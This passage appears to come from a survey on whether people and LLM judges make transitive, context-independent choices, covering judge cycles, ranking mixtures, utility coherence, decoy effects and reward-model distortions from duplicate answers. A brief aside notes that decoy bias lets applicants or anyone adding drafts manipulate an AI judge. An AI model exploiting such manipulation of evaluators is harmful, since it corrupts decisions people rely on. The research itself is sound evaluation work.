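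*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) also found that people depart from the basic axioms. Economists usually explain odd choices between gambles by dropping expected utility theory's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of gambles (and is different from the independence of irrelevant alternatives). But for the vast majority of people in the experiment, departures from that axiom were small compared with the combined departures from completeness, transitivity and the rule that a gamble with better prospects throughout is preferable. Because the comparison combines these three, it doesn't show how much of the departure comes from cyclic preferences.

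### Beyond gambles

There is much less evidence outside gambling. By 2011, Regenwetter and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had tested each subject many times without first selecting those likely to cycle. One tested five people and found no significant failures of the mixture test. The other tested 12 birds and found four significant failures.

How options are presented also seems to affect whether people's preferences are transitive. Tversky suggested that people who see options one at a time tend to form an overall impression of each, which keeps their preferences transitive, while people who see them attribute by attribute tend to add up the differences between them. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that support this. Some people still failed Regenwetter and colleagues' test,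 but people were much more consistent when the display made each option easier to take in as a whole. If this carries over to AI answers, asking people to compare two answers criterion by criterion could produce more cycles than asking them to assess each answer in full.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether individuals' preferences cycle when they compare AI answers. Chatbot Arena votes can't show this, because visitors write their own prompts and normally vote on only one pair of answers to each. In a proper test, the same person would compare all three pairs among three answers to one prompt, then repeat the comparisons. Twenty repeats would be impractical because the texts are long and readers would soon remember them, but Birnbaum's error model requires only two repeats per session, spread over many triples.

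### Noise models and stimuli

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of noise to allow. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that people make no errors but draw a new ranking for every choice. Birnbaum assumes that people make errors but keep the same preferences throughout a session, and his data favour his assumption. If people drew a new ranking each time, their answers in neighbouring sessions would be no more alike than their answers in sessions far apart. For 21 of his 22 students, answers were more alike in sessions closer together, and the relationship was statistically significant for 15 of them.

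The rest of the disagreement is about which options to test. When Tversky screened another 36 students, 13 showed the first signs of a cycle with his original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the gaps between the gambles' chances of winning. When Butler and Pogrebna changed the triple above by swapping the lowest prizes of X and Z and raising Z's top prize to £30, cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. On their control triple, only 6% of choices were cycles.

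It therefore makes little sense to ask how often people's preferences cycle without saying what they are comparing. Cycles will probably be few when the answers plainly differ in quality, and more common when each answer excels on a different criterion. To find out whether a model judge is less transitive than people, a researcher would have to give both the same triples and allow for noise in the same way.

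## Are models' judgments transitive?

Models are easier than people to test for cycles because a researcher can give a model the same pair hundreds of times, and each call starts with no memory of the last. The results still range from almost no cycles to nearly as many as coin tosses would produce, partly because the judges and tasks differ and partly because the tests handle noise differently.

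### Cycles on AlpacaEval

Like Arena-Hard, the AlpacaEval leaderboard scores each model by its win rate against one baseline model, in this case GPT-4-Turbo. Its ranking therefore assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption by having two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare three models' answers in all three pairings. To limit position bias, they averaged each judge's win probabilities over both orders of the answers.

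GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three models it compared were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 21–23% of instructions regardless of the gap in quality, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences changed with the order of the answers, so averaging over both orders probably left little except noise.

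Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles remained even when all three preferences were the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Occasional mistakes could also explain the cycles. A judge that has a fixed ranking but makes independent errors in 4% of its verdicts will produce cycles on about 4% of triples. With a 9% error rate, it will produce them on about 8%.

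Counting cycles treats near misses and flagrant violations alike. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, its preferences count as a cycle whether it picks A over C 49% of the time or never. Xu and colleagues therefore add a graded measure. They predict each win rate from the other two using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\hat P(A,B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{AC}-s_{BC})}},\qquad s_{XY}=\ln\frac{P(X,Y)}{1-P(X,Y)}.$$

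They then measure how far each observed rate is from its prediction, using a standard distance between probability distributions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence), and average the three distances. In the earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 60%. The predictions are 27%, 39% and 90%, so the score is high even though there is no cycle. GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26. Because the predictions assume a Bradley–Terry model, a high score can also mean that some pairs are harder to compare than others.

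When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, the cycles disappeared, and no three of the 20 models beat each other in a circle. But the rankings still depended on the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68%. So the two tie if either is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher if Claude 3 Opus is. When each of the 20 models took a turn as the baseline, only 20% of them kept the same rank throughout. Some of these changes were probably due to noise swapping models with almost equal win rates.

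Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other model and uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into scores, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single opponent. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. A full round robin requires matching each new model against all the existing ones. Xu and colleagues also propose a version with fewer matches that works like a binary search, matching a new model with opponents near its estimated level. On a leaderboard of 20, that takes about five matches. Both versions spread the effect of any cycles over many opponents, but they don't make the judge's preferences transitive, and the scores depend on which models take part.

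Changing the judging procedure had mixed effects. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both presentation orders instead of picking one at random reduced cycles by 17–44%. A checklist of criteria reduced them slightly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both position bias and cycles.

### Newer judges

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo are now several generations old. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested four somewhat newer judges (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1), though none is a current leading model. Each judge compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, two at a time. When the judges compared coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed cycles, depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. When Llama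 compared fluency, it produced at least one cycle on two-thirds of the documents, probably because the summaries were all fluent and therefore hard to rank.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that a low average rate of cycles can hide unreliable verdicts on particular documents. But part of the gap between the average rate and the share of documents with a cycle is due to the number of triples per document. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so at Llama's rate of 0.8%, random cycles would affect about 36% of documents. The actual figure was 33%. Mistral's cycles were more concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, random cycles would affect about 90% of documents, but only half had any. Some clustering is expected, because a single wrong verdict between the best and worst of eight summaries creates six cycles. Still, Mistral's worst document had 17 cyclic triples, while deciding every comparison by coin toss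 would produce 14 on average.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure from classical statistics that puts such counts on a common scale. If $T$ is the number of cyclic triples among $n$ options, the coefficient of consistency is

$$\zeta=1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}},\qquad T_{\max}=\begin{cases}n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd}\\ n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even.}\end{cases}$$

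The score runs from 1 for a judge with no cyclic triples to 0 for a judge with as many as possible, which is 20 for eight summaries. Mistral scores 0.15 on its worst document, below the 0.3 that a coin-tossing judge would average. As the number of options grows, the coin-tossing judge's average falls towards 0.

A judge can have a high coefficient and still produce a different ranking each time. For example, a judge that picked a new ranking at random for every run would never produce a cycle within a run, but its rankings would be worthless. A judge could also repeat the same cycles in every run and so arrive at the same final ranking each time. Pokharel and colleagues tested versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek on two high-stakes tasks, prioritising homeless households for housing services and patients in an emergency department. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings agreed most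 from run to run, so anyone choosing a judge for such a task needs both measurements. The cycle rate can be estimated by ranking fewer people, because the coefficient levelled off as the number of people grew, while the agreement between runs continued to rise.

### Do models' dollar amounts fit one utility?

A judge can rank options transitively and still give amounts of money that contradict each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, for such contradictions. Each model read a description of someone's preferences and answered two types of question about flights, apartments or hotel rooms. For the first type, it estimated the most the person would pay for an item. For the second, it was given two items with their prices and estimated how much the second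 price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two offers.

If one set of dollar values lies behind the answers, the two types of question must agree. Suppose the person would pay up to $300 for flight X and $400 for flight Y. If X costs $220 and Y costs $360, X is a bargain by $80 and Y by only $40, so Y would have to become $40 cheaper. In general, if $U$ is the most the person would pay, the price change for items $x$ and $y$ at prices $p$ and $q$ should be

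$$[U(y)-q]-[U(x)-p].$$

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers to reduce noise. They then looked for the dollar values that came closest to reproducing all the averages, without assuming anything about how an item's features affect its value. The misfit that remains is

$$T=\sqrt{\frac1Q\sum_{c}\big(\bar Y_c-m_c\big)^2},$$

where $Q$ is the number of questions, $\bar Y_c$ is the average answer to question $c$, and $m_c$ is the answer that the best-fitting values imply.

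Each model took nine tests, one for each of three preference descriptions in each of the three areas (flights, apartments and hotels). Five models had more misfit than noise could explain in all nine tests. Qwen 3.6 27B had more than noise could explain in only four, but its misfit was the largest on flights and hotels, so its answers were probably just more variable. Depending on the model, the typical misfit was 2–5% of the price for flights, 2–6% for apartments and 19–45% for hotels.

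Answers to the two types of question differed significantly on 42–88% of pairs. On 2–13% of pairs, they clearly favoured opposite offers, so a shopping assistant's choice would depend on which question its developer chose.

This test is stricter than the transitivity tests in other audits of judges, such as SAGE (2025), because two amounts can differ even when they imply the same order. Models may be no worse than the shoppers they stand in for, since people's stated prices also change with the wording of the question, and Ford and colleagues did not test people. A developer should still avoid combining answers to the two types of question as though they were on one scale.

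### One ranking with errors, or several rankings?

If a model gives different verdicts on the same pair, it may have one ranking and make errors, or it may switch between several rankings. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, looked for both patterns in ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, using Tversky's gambles and two similar sets. They ran 600 tests, half for weak transitivity and half for a mixture of rankings. Only 11 gave substantial evidence of a failure, all in versions trained for chat or to follow instructions. For most models, the mixture usually explained the choices better than weak transitivity did.

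This is weaker evidence of transitive preferences than it seems, because Song and colleagues pooled the results from the two presentation orders. A model that always picked the first gamble, whatever the gambles were, would choose each gamble in a pair half the time, and rates of 50% on every pair pass both tests.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four areas, controlling for the order of the options. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life and, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, whom a runaway car should hit. The win rates fell short of strong transitivity by significantly more than independent noise would produce in nearly every combination of model and task, even within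 a single prompt wording and order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain these choices under any "random utility model", by which they mean only an independent-noise model. The excess shortfall averaged about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The test approximates each item's score by its average win rate, so a tiny excess is weak evidence, but nine points is hard to dismiss. But even a large excess does not rule out a single ranking, because some pairs may be harder to compare than others, as with Tversky and Russo's rectangles.

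To test for several rankings, they fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

$$P(A,B)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{kA}-u_{kB})}}\right].$$

For each verdict, the model uses list of scores $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It tosses a coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows the scores $u_k$. In most cases, this mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single list. The improvement was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

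The lists sometimes reflect recognisable values. In people's choices on the moral dilemmas, the list with the most weight (59%) gave priority to children and pregnant women, and another (26%) gave priority to doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had only one list, which resembled the more common human one. But models also had several lists for factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main list, but third in lists with a combined weight of 41%. Different values can't explain that, so it looks like confused knowledge.

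Several rankings can't explain every violation either. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 on the moral dilemmas, the best fit had effectively one ranking, yet the choices still violated strong transitivity.

Wasson and colleagues found more support for a single ranking. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of 21 pairs, one set for each of six severity levels in each of two orders. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and a mixture of rankings fitted 13. Only 0.24% of the possible ways to decide 21 such pairs match a ranking, so chance would produce far fewer than 36. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

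Reversing the order of the two items in every pair also changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst before the reversal and the second least bad after it.

### Why the two results can both hold

Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicts choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether a mixture can reproduce the probabilities exactly. The second test is much harder, especially for a confident model. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, a mixture can reproduce this only if the model also picks A over C at least 98% of the time. A rate of 95% would fail, even though it agrees with the ranking A-B-C. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models, so their test made no allowance for sampling error.

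The two teams also pooled their data differently. Chawla and colleagues checked for violations within each prompt and order, but they fitted the mixture to all four prompt wordings and both orders together. If a model ranks items one way when they are presented in one order and another way when the order is reversed, the pooled choices will look like a mixture of two rankings, even if the model never switches between them within one order. Wasson and colleagues observed frequent changes of ranking, so this is a real possibility.

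Finally, Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the probability of the answer's first token (piece of text), while Chawla and colleagues sampled complete responses, some of them from reasoning models. A model that reasons may consider different things each time, such as the victims' ages in one response and whether they were crossing legally in another. It could then behave as though it were drawing from several rankings. Probabilities read before any reasoning would miss this. Fitting the mixture to one prompt and order at a time, with reasoning on and then off, would help separate these explanations.

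### How averaging can create a ranking

As noted earlier, four of Wasson and colleagues' five models passed both tests on their averaged choices, though none passed either test on all its separate sets. To see how averaging can do this, suppose a judge compares three answers under two prompt wordings:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 90% | 90% | 30% | Cycle: A, B, C, A |
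| Second wording | 30% | 30% | 90% | Cycle: A, C, B, A |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | Ranking: A, B, C |

The judge fails both the single-ranking test and the mixture test under each wording. The averages across the two wordings pass both tests, but they give a ranking that appears under neither wording.

Averaging can make a judge pass the mixture test but never make it fail. If two sets of rates each come from a mixture of rankings, so does their average, because drawing from each mixture half the time gives another mixture of rankings. Averaging can make a judge pass or fail the single-ranking test. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which one set of choices follows the ranking A-B-C and another follows B-C-A, but the averages form a cycle.

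The four models that passed on their averages all ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. This agrees with earlier research on models' moral values and with how most people rank the same principles. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the ranking from the averages did not match the ranking from any single set. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on the averages but failed it on all 12 sets. Even the agreement on the worst and least bad violations may not reflect moral principles, because human raters judged the examples of physical harm to be more severe than the examples of disloyalty at every level.

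Averages are enough for a leaderboard, but best-of-$n$ selection relies on the verdicts for a single prompt. To check whether those verdicts are transitive, a researcher has to test each prompt and order separately, before averaging.

### Do larger models have coherent utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utility Engineering* that models have coherent values, which become more coherent as models grow. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome with Thurstone's model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and the models also passed checks for transitivity.

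Choices this accurate can still form some cycles. If the other 5.6% of choices were independent errors around a fixed ranking, about 5% of triples would form a cycle, which is within the range that GPT-4-Turbo produced on AlpacaEval.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test, and that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' study and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. A medical outcome, for instance, might range from slight relief of symptoms to a complete cure. They had models compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. For each statement, a model passed if its rate of choosing the outcome over that statement never fell as the outcome improved.

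Pass rates averaged about 60% across 16 model configurations, ranging from 10% for a version of GLM-4.5 without any chat training to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they nearly always preferred the better one, so they could tell the two apart. Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning on, they averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species but only 39% for outcomes about personal freedom.

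Among the three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one did best:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, and the smallest with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it. But the chat version of GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on.

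These results conflict less with the 94% accuracy than they seem to. Each test has six steps from one version to the next, and a single small dip fails the test. If each step went in the right direction 92% of the time, independently of the others, only about 61% of tests would pass. Ajayi and colleagues found that a curve that never falls fitted the models' choice rates closely on average, so most departures from it were local dips.

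The pass rate can also be misleadingly high. A model that always chose the other statement would pass every test because its choice rate would stay at zero. A model that always picked the first slot would also pass, since its rate would stay at 50%. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average choice rates barely rose from the worst version to the best, so part of its apparent consistency may come from not responding to the improvements.

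Three sizes of one model are too few to establish how coherence changes with scale, especially since developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. The results are still evidence against coherence rising steadily with size. All these experiments also tested choices between states of the world. A model could make those choices consistently and still produce cycles when it compares three answers to a question about bread.

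## Should other answers on the menu matter?

Transitivity only constrains verdicts on separate pairs, so a judge can satisfy it and still rank two answers differently when a third is added. Several conditions address this, most of them called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but a judge can satisfy one and violate another.

### Four conditions

*Contraction consistency*, which the dinner guest violated, applies to a single chooser. It requires that the judge's pick from a menu remain its pick when a rejected answer is removed. For a judge whose verdicts vary from run to run, the natural version applies the same requirement to its most likely pick.

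*The constant-ratio rule*, Luce's condition that other answers leave the odds between A and B unchanged, applies to probabilities.

*Regularity* is a weaker condition on probabilities. An added answer may take picks from the answers already on the menu, but it can't give them any:

$$P(a\mid S)\ \ge\ P(a\mid M)\quad\text{for every smaller menu } S\subseteq M \text{ that contains } a.$$

A judge that follows the constant-ratio rule satisfies regularity, because a newcomer's weight lowers every other answer's share. A mixture of rankings also satisfies it. Any ranking that puts A first on a long menu also puts A first on a shorter menu that includes A, so A's share can't fall when other answers leave. For a judge that never varies, regularity and contraction consistency amount to the same thing, but a judge that varies can satisfy one without the other:

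| Judge | Contraction consistency (likeliest pick) | Regularity | Constant-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks each answer in proportion to a fixed weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts readers' choices when a copy of a popular answer joins the menu | No | Yes | No |
| Picks A over B 55% of the time, but picks A 65% of the time when a worse version of A joins them | Yes | No | No |

In the second row, suppose 60% of readers want a brief answer about their bread and 40% want a thorough one. With one answer of each kind, the brief one wins 60% to 40%. If a nearly identical brief answer is added, the two brief answers get 30% each and the thorough one wins with 40%. Adding the copy doesn't raise any existing answer's share, so regularity holds, but the most likely pick changes.

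*Arrow's independence*, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, applies to groups. It requires the group's ranking of A and B to depend only on how each member ranks A and B. A group can violate it even if the menu stays the same. Suppose five readers each give two points to their favourite bread answer, one to the next and none to the last. Three rank the answers A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two readers switch to B-A-C, A beats B by 8 to 7, even though every reader still ranks A and B in the same order.

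That group can still satisfy contraction consistency, as long as it keeps the same totals when an answer is withdrawn. Majority voting on each pair satisfies Arrow's condition, because only the votes on A and B decide between them, but it can violate contraction consistency. If the majorities form a cycle, whichever answer the group picks from all three will lose to one of the others in a head-to-head vote. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats independence of the menu and Arrow's independence as separate conditions on a planner who acts for many people. It argues that both force the planner to ignore valuable context, and proposes weaker versions that cover only comparable alternatives.

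### Copies

The clearest objection to the constant-ratio rule involves duplicate options. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a system that guesses someone's favourite pet, when half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the possible guesses are "dog" and "cat", each is right half the time. If "feline" is added, the constant-ratio rule gives each guess one third, because the odds between "dog" and "cat" were even and the odds between "cat" and "feline" are too. But adding a synonym for "cat" doesn't change how many people prefer dogs, so "dog" should keep its half, and "cat" and "feline" should share the rest. The economist Gérard Debreu made the same objection to Luce in 1960, using two recordings of one piece of music.

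How serious the objection is depends on what the probabilities mean. If a judge considers all three answers equally good and picks one at random, giving each a probability of one third does no harm. But if the probabilities are meant to predict the share of readers who will choose each answer, the constant-ratio rule gives the wrong prediction.

The rule also fails if the probabilities express the judge's confidence. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that the bread is dense because it rose too briefly, which would make answer A the best, and 40% sure of another cause, which would make B the best. A reworded copy of A is right in exactly the same circumstances as A. The two should share the 60%, leaving B with 40%. The constant-ratio rule would cut B to 25%, as though repeating a diagnosis made it more likely to be true. (A second writer who reached the same diagnosis independently would be evidence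 for it, but a copy is not.)

### How copies can mislead training

Developers who train a reward model on human choices usually build in the constant-ratio rule. The model gives each answer a reward, which is the logarithm of the answer's weight in Luce's formula, and training adjusts the rewards until the formula matches the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains a language model to write answers that earn high rewards.

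Xu and colleagues show how this can train the language model to write the kind of answer most people like less. On the menu with two brief answers and one thorough one, people chose them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The reward that reproduces these rates is higher for the thorough answer by $\ln(40/30)$, or about 0.29, although 60% of people prefer a brief one. With one answer of each kind, people choose the brief answer 60% of the time, and its reward is correctly higher by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41.

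The menus don't all have to contain the same mix. Suppose there are two kinds of answer and each menu has $n$ drafts, each of which is of the popular kind with probability $\zeta$. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training favours the unpopular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below

$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{n}}{1-\zeta^{n}-(1-\zeta)^{n}}.$$

This is the average share of popular drafts on the menus that contain both kinds. With two drafts per menu, it is always one half, so the kind of answer most people prefer wins. With four drafts per menu and $\zeta=0.8$, it is 66%, so a kind of answer that 60% of people prefer will lose. A system that already writes mostly popular answers is therefore at greater risk of learning to stop writing them.

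They reproduced the failure with a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, under instructions that led it to choose an informative answer about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. After training on menus with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it did so less than half the time. In those menus, the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it used one prompt and simulated annotators, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

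Pairs mostly avoid the problem because it requires an answer, its copy and a rival on the same menu. Some training methods fail even with pairs. One is inclusive learning, which weights each answer by the language model's probability of writing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer one that has 100. To match the votes, each wording of the first idea must be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. The first idea's total probability is then 15/115, or 13%. Because longer messages can be worded in more ways, Xu and colleagues expect such training to favour long answers.

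Near-copies also distort pairwise scores, though less severely. The better of two similar answers tends to win more often than their scores predict, just as Savage's child easily chose the bicycle with a bell over the plain one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Compared with pairs of unrelated models, the log-odds between two versions of one model were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts. The ratio was 1.26 for two sizes of a model and 1.12 for other pairs from the same lab. Related models also tied more often.

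Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order, since about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. Direct votes between the two versions measure this better than their scores do.

### Decoys and compromises

Copies are a counterexample to the constant-ratio rule but not to regularity. In a 1963 experiment on gambles, people also violated the constant-ratio rule while satisfying regularity. They showed the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes its share mainly from the options most like it. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed.

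*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reports an experiment designed to violate regularity, the axiom that adding an option to a menu can't raise another option's share. In it, 153 business students made choices in six categories, including cars, beers and restaurants, with each option described by two attributes. In the beer example, the target was 80 cents cheaper than its competitor but scored 20 points lower on quality. A decoy might match the target's price and score another 10 points lower. That decoy is plainly worse than the target, but not plainly worse than the competitor, which costs more. When a decoy was added to the menu, one car's share rose from 44% to 66%, an increase known as the *attraction effect*.

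The effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students made the choices again without the decoys, and the targets' share was 53%, down from 56% with them. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

In the *compromise effect*, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, people choose an option more often when a new option makes it the middle one. In one experiment, people split evenly between two cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When the choice also included a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the cheapest.

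Adding an option can't raise an existing option's share under any mixture of rankings, so these effects can't come from differences in taste alone. Huber and colleagues suggest several causes. A decoy with very low quality stretches the range of quality on the menu, which can make the target's shortfall look smaller. People may also compare the options in pairs and choose the one with the most wins. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and so are B and the decoy A−, but A always beats A−. In a round robin, A averages 1.5 wins and B averages one. A developer who ranks drafts by counting wins would therefore create an attraction effect even if the judge's verdict on A and B never changed.

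Adding up ranks across criteria does the same. Suppose A is clearer than B, and B is more accurate than A. With two points for first place on each criterion and one for second, they tie at three. Now add A−, which is slightly worse than A on both criteria but still clearer than B:

| Answer | Points for clarity | Points for accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A− | 2 | 1 | 3 |

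The decoy pushes B down to third on clarity, so A wins. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that this kind of rule can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. An answer that comes second on both criteria gets four points, the same as one that comes first on one and last on the other, so the compromise gains no advantage. A judge that scores each criterion on a fixed scale, instead of ranking the answers, avoids the attraction effect.

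### The replication dispute

Two papers in 2014 questioned whether the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies, with between 68 and 681 people each, in which people could taste, see or recognise the options, including drinks, jelly beans, films and hotel rooms with photographs. None of the studies found an attraction effect. The target's share rose in only three of them, by at most five percentage points, and in some it fell sharply. In one study, adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to the menu reduced the share choosing the regular grape drink from 53% to 39%.

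Frederick and colleagues then varied only how they presented the options. In a study of 507 people, the choice was between a likely win of $197 and a riskier gamble on $516, with or without a decoy that was worse than the riskier gamble. The decoy raised the share of people choosing the riskier gamble from 14% to 28% when the chance of winning appeared as a number, but only from 24% to 26% when it appeared as the shaded part of a disc. A second study with 791 people found the same contrast. They conclude that the effect depends largely on describing every attribute by a number, which makes it easy to compare the options one attribute at a time.

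The other paper, by Yang and Lynn, reported further failures to find the effect. Defenders replied that the experiments were poor tests. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argues that a decoy will have little influence if people have stronger reasons for their choice or are unlikely to notice that it is inferior. For example, adding a weaker grape drink to the menu won't lead someone who dislikes grape drinks to choose one. Huber, Payne and Puto, who had first reported the effect, maintained that it reappears when researchers keep the main features of the original design. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) still describes the effect's scope as uncertain, though the effect once seemed large and easy to replicate, and cites a 2021 study by Trendl and colleagues as further grounds for doubt.

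Both sides can accept that decoys work when people compare numbers and can easily see that the decoy is worse. Chatbot answers are prose, so decoys may have little influence on someone who just reads them. But a judge that first fills in a table of scores for clarity, accuracy and so on would be comparing numbers, the format in which decoys influenced people most.

### Decoys and added options in models

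Early evidence on models comes from choices between options described by numbers. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates with two equally important qualifications. For a nursing post, one candidate had three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and another had six and three. The decoy had two and five. They averaged the results over all six candidate orders. The decoy made the candidate it resembled more likely to get the job in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect.

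Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit this by submitting a second, weaker CV. Anyone who can add drafts to a judge's menu could try the same.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found less consistent results with still older models choosing between products. Adding a decoy changed the target's share by between −18 and +24 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the target was the cheaper or more expensive option. Random choice probably explains some of the falls, because a model that picks at random chooses the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, a fall of 17 points.

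The most careful test used JEV, the model that returns option probabilities instead of text. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to JEV under a preregistered plan. JEV labeled texts, mostly customer requests, by purpose or topic. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then measured how a third label changed the odds between them. They balanced the order of the two original labels, and repeated every call to subtract run-to-run noise.

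Every type of added label shifted the odds. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. Paraphrases caused the largest shifts, about 0.5 on the customer requests. A shift of 0.3 would lower a probability of 70% to about 63% or raise it to about 76%. The top choice changed less often. On banking requests, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed JEV's top choice 5–6% of the time, compared with 1% for a plain repeat. The shift in log-odds grew with the length of the list, reaching about 1.0 with 255 labels.

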